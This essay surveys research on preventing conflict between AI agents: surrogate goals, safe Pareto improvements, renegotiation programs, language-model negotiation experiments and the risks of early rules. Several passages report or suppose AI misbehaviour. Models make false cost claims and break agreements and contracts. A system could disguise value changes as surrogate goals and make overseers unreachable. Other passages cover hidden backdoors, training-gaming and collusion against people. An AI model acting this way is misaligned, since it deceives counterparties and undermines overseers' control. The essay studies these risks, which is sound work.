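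Bob might also put more pressure on Alice by threatening both to kill her and to make the sphere. Baumann suggests that Alice should care about the sphere's size, so that Bob can increase the pressure by threatening to make a larger one instead. Another problem is that a threat to kill Alice also frightens her relatives, who won't fear the sphere unless they adopt a related goal.

Finally, the surrogate shouldn't affect the agent's behaviour when nobody is threatening it. Choosing a very rare object as the surrogate helps, since Alice won't often come across platinum spheres of that size. She could also care only about spheres that somebody made to carry out a threat. An AI system with such a goal would have to distinguish threats from ordinary trade, which Baumann considers quite difficult.

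### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, which leave nobody worse off no matter how the parties would otherwise have bargained. The parties therefore don't have to predict the outcome or agree on a fair split.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) illustrates this with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission of experts, which can raise an army either to invade the desert or only to defend its own territory. The payoffs are as follows, with Aliceland's first.

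| | Bobbesia invades | Bobbesia defends |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland invades | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland defends | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The countries could also do without armies and send only their leaders to claim the desert. If both leaders claimed it, there would be no war and each country would get 1. But if only one country had an army, it would get 5 and the other would get −5, so each commission raises an army.

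The parliaments can prevent a war without knowing what their commissions would do:

1. Each parliament forbids its commission to raise an army. The commission can only decide whether to send its leader to claim the desert.
2. Each parliament rewards its commission as if two competing claims were a war, so the commissions get −3 each if both leaders claim the desert.
3. Each instruction applies only if the other parliament has given the same one. Otherwise, one country could keep its army and invade its unarmed neighbour.

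The commissions now face the same numbers as in the table, so they should make the same choices. Where those choices would have led to war, both leaders now claim the desert. The commissions receive their penalty, but each country gets 1 instead of −3.

In the game's only symmetric equilibrium, each commission demands the desert with probability one quarter, so war breaks out 6.25 per cent of the time. Each country's expected payoff is 0.75 by default and 1 under the new instructions. The parliaments don't need these figures, because the new instructions are at least as good for both countries in every case.

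The argument assumes that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is reasonable for a commission that cares only about its reward. But human experts who knew that no army existed might be bolder, just as a target might refuse more often when a threat is harmless.

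Sometimes only one side has to change its instructions. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, one robot has an incentive to steal a shared resource, so a second robot guards it closely, which slows both robots down. If the first robot's owner makes it unable to steal, the second robot no longer has to guard the resource so closely. The robots must also choose which of two projects to work on, and their owners prefer different ones. The first owner therefore adjusts its robot's goals to keep the structure of that choice the same, so the second owner doesn't have to worry about a worse outcome.

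### How a renegotiation program works

A program can also build a safe improvement into its own bargaining strategy. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines two AI systems, A and B, negotiating over which values to give a successor. A demands 50 per cent of the influence and B demands 80 per cent. If they can't agree, each will try to take over, and B will trigger a doomsday device.

Each side could instead submit a renegotiation program, which contains its original program and a proposal for what to do if the original programs clash. The two programs would then proceed like this:

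1. Each program reads the other and checks whether it can renegotiate. If the other can't, it follows its original program.
2. If both can renegotiate, each works out what would happen if the original programs met. Here, the demands add up to 130 per cent, so the result would be the doomsday device.
3. Each program looks up its own proposal for replacing that result. Suppose both propose that A and B still fight for control, but without doomsday devices.
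4. Since the proposals match, both programs carry them out. If the proposals had differed, the programs would have kept to their original strategies.

A still demands 50 per cent and B still demands 80 per cent, so neither has weakened its bargaining position. They will still fight, which may do great harm, but both prefer this to the use of a doomsday device.

### When agents prefer to renegotiate

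An agent may be reluctant to agree in advance to renegotiate, even if renegotiating would later benefit everyone, if it fears that its willingness will invite tougher treatment. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) identifies conditions under which agents don't have this fear. The paper assumes that each agent chooses what seems best given its own beliefs about the other side's program, even if those beliefs are wrong.

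Suppose an agent is certain that nobody will punish it for adding a renegotiation step to its program, meaning that if the two programs don't renegotiate, the other side will treat it exactly as it would have without the step. Adding the step then can't leave the agent worse off, because it either keeps the original result or gets a better one. DiGiovanni and colleagues conclude that such agents will always use some renegotiation program if they also prefer to renegotiate when their expected payoffs are equal.

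This doesn't determine which improvement to use. In the main example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting and get nothing unless they choose the same slot.

| Slot chosen by both | First assistant's payoff | Second assistant's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |

If each agent insists on its favourite slot, both get 0. If each will renegotiate only to its favourite, they still cannot agree, because they now have the same disagreement about which improvement to make.

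To reduce this problem, the programs can announce sets of acceptable outcomes. If the sets overlap, a rule agreed beforehand picks an outcome from the overlap that can't be improved for one side without hurting the other. The first assistant can list both its favourite slot and slot 3. It loses nothing by accepting slot 3, provided it offers this only when the alternative is worse. Slot 3 gives the second assistant no more than it would get by giving in completely, so the offer doesn't reward it for being stubborn.

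Under similar assumptions about punishment, DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each agent will be willing to use a program of this kind. When all agents do, each gets at least the lowest payoff it could receive in any efficient outcome, one that can't be improved for one side without hurting the other. In the scheduling example, this guarantees each assistant 1 instead of 0, but they may still end up with a total of 2 instead of the possible 4. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that, in general, these programs can't guarantee an agent more than this lowest efficient payoff.

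The guarantee is worth much more in a dispute that could end in disaster. Suppose two agents dispute a prize worth 1, and a fight would leave each with −100. The worst efficient outcome for either is to concede the whole prize and get 0. The agents might still waste the prize, but each is sure to avoid the loss of 100.

These results apply to agents that can read each other's programs exactly, know each other's payoffs and have agreed on the selection rule. Both sides must choose the same rule, but this is easier than agreeing on a split, because neither side gains from one rule over another once it can adjust its list of acceptable outcomes.

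### Token games, payments and bets

Oesterheld and Conitzer's parliaments need to control how their commissions value each outcome. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) studies an approach that doesn't change the players' goals. In a "token game", the players first commit to particular actions for every combination of words they might write down. Each player then secretly writes down a word, and they reveal the words together.

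One example is a game of Chicken in which player 2 has a third option, to concede. Conceding gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing, so player 2 would normally rather swerve. The players agree to these rules:

| Words written | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What the players do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Hold a lottery between both daring and both swerving |
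| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays it 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays it 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays it 4 |

Every new payoff is half the original plus 2.5, so the game has the same structure and the players should write the action they would otherwise have taken. Nobody is worse off in any row. But if both write "dare", the lottery still makes them crash with probability 5/12. The players choose the words themselves and face the real payoffs, so a clash has to stay unpleasant for the game to keep its structure.

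This doesn't work in every game. Without the option to concede, the three peaceful outcomes would already have the highest possible total payoff, 6, so the players couldn't change any of them in a way that benefits both. Making only the crash less harmful would change the game's structure and encourage the players to dare.

An outside investor can solve this problem. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that the players sell the investor a contract whose value depends on the words they write. For example, if both write "dare", they could both swerve, get 3 each, and then pay the investor 12 each. Both would end up with −9, as in a crash, but without crashing. If the investor thought this had a 10 per cent chance of happening, the contract would be worth 2.4 in advance, and each player could keep 1.2 whatever happened later.

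Such contracts can produce a safe improvement in nearly every game where the players' total payoff can vary. In computer experiments on random games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld's additions, especially payments between players, made safe improvements substantially more common and larger than earlier methods did. But real disputes may not resemble random games, and no payment a state could make to an investor would hurt it as much as a nuclear war.

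### The gap in the justification

An agent may have a better option than a safe improvement on the default. If Aliceland's parliament can bind its commission, it could order an invasion regardless of what Bobbesia does, and hope that Bobbesia finds out in time to back down. The original argument shows that both countries prefer the new instructions to the default, but not why they would compare only those two options, a gap Oesterheld has pointed out himself.

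One reply is to find improvements that work for any original strategy, including aggressive ones. DiGiovanni and colleagues try to do this by letting agents add a renegotiation step to whatever program they would have chosen. For example, Aliceland could keep its order to invade and add a proposal for avoiding the damage if Bobbesia has also ordered an invasion.

Oesterheld's other reply is to have an agent adopt a surrogate goal before it decides, separately, whether to make other commitments. An agent that already has the surrogate goal cares about the threats its demands may provoke, whereas one that sets its demands first may make them larger because it expects the threats to be harmless. Neither reply fully solves the problem, since the first relies on assumptions about punishment and the second relies on agents making the decisions in the right order.

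### Higher demands when conflict is cheaper

People may take more risks when they are insured, and agents may likewise demand more if they expect a clash to do little harm. The game of Chicken used earlier to illustrate commitment races shows how serious this could be. In that game, each agent commits to a large demand with probability 0.12, both get −2 if they clash, and each agent's expected payoff is 0.464.

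Suppose a safe improvement raises the payoff from a clash from −2 to 0. If the agents keep making the same demands, each has an expected payoff of about 0.493. But if they treat this as a new game, each commits with probability 0.6 in the symmetric equilibrium. They then clash 36 per cent of the time instead of 1.44 per cent, and each has an expected payoff of 0.32. The improvement then makes them worse off on average but still removes the worst outcome, so someone who cares mainly about preventing catastrophes might accept this.

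An agent may refuse to take part in the improvement if it expects its counterpart to demand more as a result. The Center on Long-Term Risk is considering two conditions that would reassure the agent. Under "participation independence", an agent's demands don't depend on whether its counterpart takes part. "Foreknowledge independence" is stricter, because the agent's demands also mustn't depend on whether it expected its counterpart to take part.

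In the successor example, B's program demands 80 per cent whether or not A's program can renegotiate, so it satisfies the first condition. But B's designers might have made it demand 50 per cent if they hadn't expected A to help them avoid the doomsday device. In that case the program fails the second condition, and A couldn't tell this from the program's code. The Center on Long-Term Risk doesn't yet know whether the second condition is necessary.

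### Chains of surrogates

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who independently thought of a similar idea, objects that an agent with a surrogate goal would have a reason to protect that goal with another. Once Alice cares about platinum spheres, she doesn't want Bob to make one, so she might adopt a second harmless goal, then a third. She might also want to delete the sphere from her goals so that nobody could threaten her with it.

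Each new surrogate in the chain has to be slightly more attractive to threaten than the last. According to the Effective Altruism Foundation agenda, the target may therefore end up giving away much more than it would have with a single surrogate. If each surrogate reduces what the threatener loses by carrying out a threat by 0.1, the threatener's expected profit rises from 0.6 to 1.2 after ten surrogates. After 40, the threatener loses nothing by carrying out the threat, and its expected profit is 3.

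Baumann replies that Alice could commit to not changing her goals again, or could care about keeping them as they are. He admits it isn't clear how to do this without also preventing useful changes. Some agents might avoid the problem by never changing their goals. They would respond to certain harmless threats as if those threats mattered, because they had worked out in advance that this policy served their real goals best. Such an agent has no new goal to protect, so no reason to start a chain.

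### Tests with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could respond to surrogate threats as they would to real ones. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a place in its directory. The real threat is to spend money on spreading rumours about the restaurant, and the surrogate threat is to burn the same amount of money, so the direct cost to the company is equal. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

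They compared four methods:

- A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, taught the model to answer surrogate threats as it had answered real ones.
- A three-step procedure asked the model, in separate conversations, to detect a surrogate threat, rewrite it as the equivalent real threat, and respond to the rewritten version.
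- A variant of the three-step procedure used a model fine-tuned for the rewriting.

The separate conversations matter because they keep the model that makes the final decision from learning that the threat is harmless, which could lead it to refuse.

Fine-tuning matched the models' usual responses most closely. The three-step procedure was almost as close, and the simple prompt did much worse. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. In a separate set of 1,216 scenarios about burning money without any threat, it changed the models' choices by about 1 to 5 per cent, compared with about 9 per cent for fine-tuning. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus perform much worse on general tests of ability, apparently because the model refused more questions.

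These experiments show that the behaviour is possible, but the models needed a lot of help. Some seemed inclined never to give in to threats, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the researchers had to adjust the instructions before testing. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite many of the threats, so the three-step procedure produced usable results in only 55 scenarios. Developers have since replaced these models with much stronger ones, which may behave differently.

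The experiments also measured only the target's behaviour, so they didn't test whether threateners would believe in the surrogate goal or choose to threaten it. The target may have to respond to surrogate threats almost exactly as it does to real ones. In the opening illustration, if the target yielded to surrogate threats 37 per cent of the time instead of 40, the threatener would expect 0.24 from threatening the surrogate and 0.6 from the real threat, so it wouldn't switch.

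Real disputes would also involve more than a choice between yielding and refusing. A target can answer negative advertising with a positive campaign, but has no obvious equivalent response to a threat to burn money.

### What the surroundings must supply

Agents can use these arrangements only if others can check their commitments. A surrogate goal requires the threatener to verify how the target will behave, and renegotiation requires both sides to inspect programs. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe improvements based on commitments that are easier to check, because others can verify them after the event. Infrastructure for payments and inspections could therefore support some safe improvements before anyone can read an advanced AI system's goals.

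Whoever sets the rules for a marketplace or a negotiation could also use the theory to compare two sets of rules for AI agents. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers an outsider who chooses which of two games other people will play. The outsider may be able to show that one game is safely better without predicting which equilibrium the players will reach.

Laws against extortion could make surrogate goals backfire. Suppose the law adds an expected punishment of 1 for a threat to kill, but nothing for a threat to burn one's own money. In the opening illustration, the threatener would then expect −0.4 from the real threat but still gain 0.66 from the surrogate threat. A target with a surrogate goal would therefore face extortion that the law would otherwise have deterred. To prevent this, the law would have to punish both kinds of threat equally, even though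 the surrogate threat looks absurd.

AI developers could also accidentally rule out these arrangements. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of a rule that forbids an AI system to change its values without human approval. The rule is a sensible protection against systems drifting from what their developers want. But if a war between AI systems killed everyone who could give approval, the surviving system could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't consult humans.

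That exception needs careful wording because a system with bad intentions could describe any change to its values as a surrogate goal, and might gain from making its overseers unreachable. Developers could avoid some of this risk by building in a surrogate goal from the start, or by approving in advance a narrow policy for responding to harmless threats. As the Center points out, an agent can treat a surrogate threat as seriously as a real one without changing its preferences more broadly.

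The Center wants to collect scenarios in which developers or AI systems lose these options, and turn them into a short checklist for both. It also plans to explain the issue to technical staff at AI companies, and may suggest that training data include good material about safe improvements. It is developing a benchmark to test which parts of this research AI systems can do. Its informal, unpublished impression so far is that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe improvements, even with a lot of background material.

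## Whether advanced agents would avoid conflict unaided, and when to act

Treaties, hotlines and surrogate goals take effort to set up, which would be pointless if capable agents avoided damaging conflict anyway. There is a serious argument that they would. War leaves both sides worse off than some settlement would, and an intelligent agent can see this and has good reason to look for one. Developers also have commercial reasons to build agents that negotiate well.

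Allan Dafoe, lead author of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, called the strongest version of this view the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice non-profit. Under this hypothesis, AI systems get better at cooperating as they become more generally capable, until they can solve even global coordination problems. People could then concentrate on making AI safe and aligned, and leave preventing conflict to the AI systems. Dafoe thinks the hypothesis is important to test, and gives several reasons to doubt it.

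### How capable agents might keep the peace

Clifton describes two methods. Agents could let each other inspect copies of themselves until each understands what the other has committed to. They could also perform a "value handshake", in which they build a successor whose goal is to carry out a treaty between them. Dafoe credits the researcher Carl Shulman with the most compelling account of how this might work:

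1. Two AI systems agree on terms, for example that a successor will give 60 per cent weight to A's goals and 40 per cent to B's.
2. They build the successor together from the ground up.
3. Each verifies that it doesn't secretly favour the other side and has no backdoor, meaning a hidden trigger that would change its behaviour.
4. Both hand over power to it.

This would also deal with shifts in power, because neither side would later be strong enough to reopen the terms. The optimists also have some support from theory. According to DiGiovanni and Clifton's folk theorem, agents that can bind themselves and disclose information conditionally always have a peaceful equilibrium available.

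### Early competition and missing skills

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni reply that agents may face their first dangerous disputes before they can use these methods. One reason is competition. Suppose two AI systems that can't read each other dispute a prize worth 1. If both spend a year making themselves transparent, they split the prize evenly. If neither does, they sometimes fight, and each expects 0.48. A system that does the work alone falls behind and gets 0.3, while its rival gets 0.7. Whatever the other does, each does better by skipping the work, so neither does it. They can't yet make a binding promise to do it together.

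The argument depends on how much the work of becoming transparent sets a system back. If a system that became transparent alone still got 0.49, it would do so even if its rival refused. Clifton thinks the problem is most plausible early on, when several AI systems are becoming powerful at about the same time.

An early system might also be able to start a destructive conflict before it can design a successor, examine a rival's inner workings or foresee its own future disputes. It would then be little better than humans at proving its intentions. By 2026, AI models could break into computer systems well enough to alarm governments, but nobody could prove what a large model would do. Breaking into computers is a long way from starting a war, but verification tools seem even further from what a value handshake needs.

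Dafoe thinks AI systems might even find cooperation harder than people do. Humans share a biology and much of their culture, and two democracies can read each other's newspapers. AI systems could have stranger goals and be more willing to take risks. Most people get less out of each extra unit of wealth, so they might accept a guaranteed quarter of a prize instead of a 50% chance of getting all of it. An AI system that valued every unit equally would insist on half. A rival that didn't know which kind of agent it faced could easily demand too much.

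Being able to read each other's internals might not help agents avoid conflict, because an agent has little reason to let a rival read its internals during a negotiation. The first agent could also hide a backdoor so subtle that the rival would misinterpret everything it read.

In another interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman himself distinguished early disputes from later ones. Once AI technology is mature, rival states can each train their own trustworthy advisers from textbook methods. Early on, a state that is behind can't properly assess the leader's AI, and the leader may refuse to hand over the model because its bargaining power comes from its lead. The method that makes peace easy for mature agents may therefore be unavailable when states negotiate the first important deal.

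Both obstacles should fade with time, but simulating a complex rival to learn how willing it is to fight might still take a lot of resources, and verifying what the rival has disclosed may stay difficult. This matters less if the two sides can reach a settlement using rougher information, such as proof that each is strong enough to make an attack unwise.

### Why perfect credibility is not enough

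Even if agents overcome all of these obstacles and can prove any commitment they make, they may still make incompatible ones. In the 2023 post *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni distinguishes two problems that optimists tend to merge. In a collective action problem, the agents agree on which outcome they want and only need a way to reach it. In a bargaining problem, many outcomes are better for both than fighting, but the agents disagree about which to choose. Better technology for making commitments solves the collective action problem, but in a bargaining problem it also lets each agent commit to its own favourite outcome.

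A sensible gamble can lead to a wasteful war. In the game of Chicken used earlier, an agent gains by committing to a large demand if it thinks its rival is less than 12 per cent likely to do the same. If each puts that chance at 5 per cent, each expects 0.66 from committing and about 0.49 from holding back, so both commit and get −2. More intelligence would improve their estimates, but each is trying to predict a rival that may be deliberately ignoring its decision.

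A common argument is that sensible agents would avoid conflict by committing to a fair demand and rejecting unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. DiGiovanni replies that this policy prevents conflict reliably only if nearly every agent follows it or the others adapt to it. An agent that follows the policy refuses to adapt to others so that they can't exploit it, so it can't be confident that they won't refuse for the same reason.

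Highly capable agents might converge on the same way of bargaining, as they might on the same way of doing arithmetic. But the best way for an agent to bargain depends on which opponents it expects to meet, and agents with different histories may have learned to expect different ones. Agents may also have to bargain before they are capable enough to converge.

DiGiovanni expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but he objects to treating this as settled. He doesn't claim that aggressive demands will be normal, and fair demands are less risky because more agents accept them. The optimistic case is therefore a reasonable guess about most encounters between mature agents, but it is much less reassuring about early encounters, or about the rare ones where both sides gamble.

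### How current models bargain

Recent experiments test whether bargaining skill grows with general ability. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) gives the clearest support for the view that advanced agents would avoid conflict unaided. It compared language models negotiating supply contracts with a theoretical benchmark, in which rational agents agree within two rounds whenever a deal would benefit both. More capable models realised more of the available gains and more reliably avoided contracts that left them worse off.

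Other results are less encouraging. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that when models were given information about what the other side wanted, they understood it accurately and early. But they often responded to those wishes without asking for something valuable in return, so the information didn't reliably help them. The opening offers largely determined the final agreements. When the researchers required each model to state what it wanted in exchange for a concession, its individual moves looked more strategic, but the agreements were no more efficient.

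Some mistakes are more basic. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites 2024 findings that models frequently accepted offers worse than their alternatives, and suggests that their early training rewards fluency and agreeableness over sustained pursuit of a goal. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes tried to accept trades that would have lost it money, although it knew its own costs or how much it valued the goods. In one case a safeguard blocked the trade. In the same experiments, a negotiation between Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.1 included a false claim about costs.

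Keeping an agreement is a separate skill, and the evidence on it is less encouraging. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) describes agents that discussed how to share a limited supply and then each submitted a claim. Their claims exceeded the supply in 15.7 per cent of rounds. A language model judge found that agents had abandoned an agreement in 41.7 per cent of those rounds, or about 6.5 per cent of all rounds. Sometimes an agent proposed a plan, its partner accepted, and the proposer then claimed more than the plan allowed. The researchers suspect that the models lose track of how their words relate to their later actions, which would make this partly a failure of competence, not only of good faith.

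In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), models negotiated less valuable contracts than a simple program that gradually made concessions. They also left out useful provisions for changing circumstances, and broke contracts when they gained by it. Telling them not to break contracts, or giving them incentives based on repeated dealings, made violations less common but often reduced the value they got. The paper concludes that AI agents will need real institutional incentives to comply. This fits earlier experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, in which models cooperated well under contracts that automatically changed the payoffs.

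All of these tests involve trade or shared resources, so they don't show how a model would handle a threat of war. Models may also improve quickly. But models can already work out what another party wants, and are much less reliable at using that to reach a good agreement and keep it, which suggests that the first ability arrives earlier. Dafoe warns against taking comfort in how pleasant today's models are. Being nice is different from being good at cooperating, and a company that sends an agent to negotiate will want it to represent the company faithfully rather than be nice.

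### Wars between aligned systems

An AI system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its overseer wants. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022), the last part of Clifton's series with Martin and DiGiovanni, argues that a war could break out even if every powerful system were intent-aligned and no overseer wanted one. It considers wars that the overseers would not have endorsed, after careful reflection, when they deployed their systems. The timing matters because an overseer may approve an attack in a crisis that better preparation would have prevented.

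Such a war can happen only if the systems either lack some skill they need to cooperate or misunderstand what their overseers want from a negotiation, and consulting the overseers then fails to correct the mistake.

Opaque designs could cause both. Suppose two companies rush to deploy aligned systems that outsiders can't inspect. Years later the companies have a dispute that both overseers want to settle, but neither system can prove that it won't strike first. Each system correctly advises its overseer that waiting is dangerous, and each overseer reluctantly agrees to attack. The systems consult their overseers properly, but this doesn't prevent the attack because the decisive mistake was choosing opaque designs, which would take longer to change than the crisis allows.

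Early commitments raise a similar problem. An aligned system might bind its successor to a demand that looked sensible after a quick analysis. If the commitment is truly binding, an overseer who has second thoughts a week later cannot undo it.

Consultation can also fail. Years of advice from AI systems might unintentionally distort what the overseers value, so that they approve things they would once have rejected. A disaster might leave them unable to answer, and the system would then act on its own guess about how bad they would consider a war. Clifton adds that a system that learns from people's choices may copy biases that make them more hostile than they would endorse, such as the assumption that any gain for the other side is a loss for their own.

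An aligned system may also cause a conflict by obeying an order whose consequences its overseer doesn't want. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that if AI progresses fairly slowly, the first AGI will be too weak to stop rival projects cleanly. If ordered to stop them, it would have to hack into them and then monitor everyone to prevent new ones, which could fail or escalate to nuclear conflict.

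Defenders of alignment can answer much of this. An aligned system should check its understanding before doing anything irreversible, and a capable one should warn its overseer about opaque designs and hasty commitments. Overseers could forbid irrevocable commitments without their approval. These safeguards should prevent many mistakes when there is time to use them, but they work less well when a rival is about to commit first. An aligned system's honesty towards its own overseer also doesn't prove anything to the other side. Nor does alignment help when an overseer truly wants a war, which is more a political problem than a technical one.

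### What can wait for later agents

If aligned AI assistants will soon do research much faster than people can, it makes sense to leave some of this work to them. Clifton and his co-authors accept this, and recommend that researchers give less priority to questions they can postpone. Good candidates are the theory of fair bargaining and the detailed design of a jointly built successor, which nobody could build today. Leaving these questions open does little harm as long as nobody makes an irrevocable commitment based on a bad answer.

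But delegation has limits. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects that people may struggle to tell whether an AI system's conceptual work is correct. Serious bargaining might also begin before the assistants are good enough.

Some arrangements therefore have to exist before that bargaining starts:

- Developers need designs that outsiders can inspect, because adding this later may require replacing the whole system.
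- Overseers need instructions on which commitments their systems may make and which lines of reasoning to discourage. Clifton and his co-authors propose a manual for this. It doesn't have to solve bargaining theory, only to prevent irreversible mistakes while better methods develop.
- Rivals need people they trust to take part in building or auditing important models. Shulman regards this human side as quite important, and such trust takes time to build.
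- Developers need to avoid training that rewards systems for harming each other.

The deadline for the last of these could be especially early. Once a system understands its training and behaves well only to pass it, changing the rewards may no longer change its goals. Before then, removing the rewards that encourage spite could help even if alignment later fails, and developers wouldn't have to predict the system's exact goals. Clifton and his co-authors think such broad changes are more likely to survive misalignment than detailed instruction in bargaining.

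Dafoe makes a general argument for starting early by comparing cooperation to safety. Both will probably improve somewhat without special effort, but early investment can bring the improvements before the most dangerous systems arrive.

### The danger of fixing the wrong rules

Acting early means relying on poor forecasts, so rules written for today's companies and chatbots may not suit the agents that eventually negotiate. Whoever benefits from a bad rule will defend it. Work on cooperation could also help AI systems collude against people.

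Shulman has a similar worry about pausing AI research. He thinks a pause would be far more valuable when AI is close to automating its own development than it was when campaigners first proposed one, and that a voluntary early pause could use up the chance for a later one. He also thinks the least cautious companies and states would gain influence while the others waited. He is more favourable to reporting requirements, which let governments see what is happening and act later, and to a binding agreement among all the great powers. His argument about pauses also counts against using scarce political support to build elaborate institutions for bargaining between AI systems.

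Whether to wait before setting a rule depends on what would happen without one. Suppose a rule is worth 10 if it suits the circumstances and −10 if it doesn't. Suppose also that today's designers have a 60 per cent chance of getting it right, that better-informed designers later would have a 90 per cent chance, and that there is a 20 per cent chance serious bargaining starts before the later designers act.

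| Policy | Expected value if having no rule does no harm | Expected value if having no rule loses 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a permanent rule now | 2 | 2 |
| Wait for the later designers | 6.4 | −13.6 |
| Adopt a rule now and let the later designers replace it | 6.8 | 6.8 |

Waiting is better than adopting a permanent rule if going without a rule is harmless, but much worse if going without one could be disastrous. A rule that people can replace does best in both cases. But if the strongest side can block every revision, a replaceable rule is worth only 2, the same as a permanent one, so the procedure for revising the rule matters as much as its content.

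Some recent proposals would leave room to change course in this way. Rodriguez and Cox introduce a July 2026 interview with Kokotajlo about a plan for the United States and China to slow AI development, spread the power it brings and keep the arrangement reversible. Even with the slowdown, only 8 per cent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s under the plan, and few people could design permanent institutions for a society that different from their own.

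Simple rules depend less on accurate forecasts than detailed ones do. The automatic trading halt that interrupted the flash crash of 2010 didn't require anyone to predict which programs would cause trouble. Requiring AI systems to wait before making an irrevocable commitment could work similarly, since the delay would be useful under many theories of bargaining. Writing a rule that fixed how they must divide resources would require much better forecasts.
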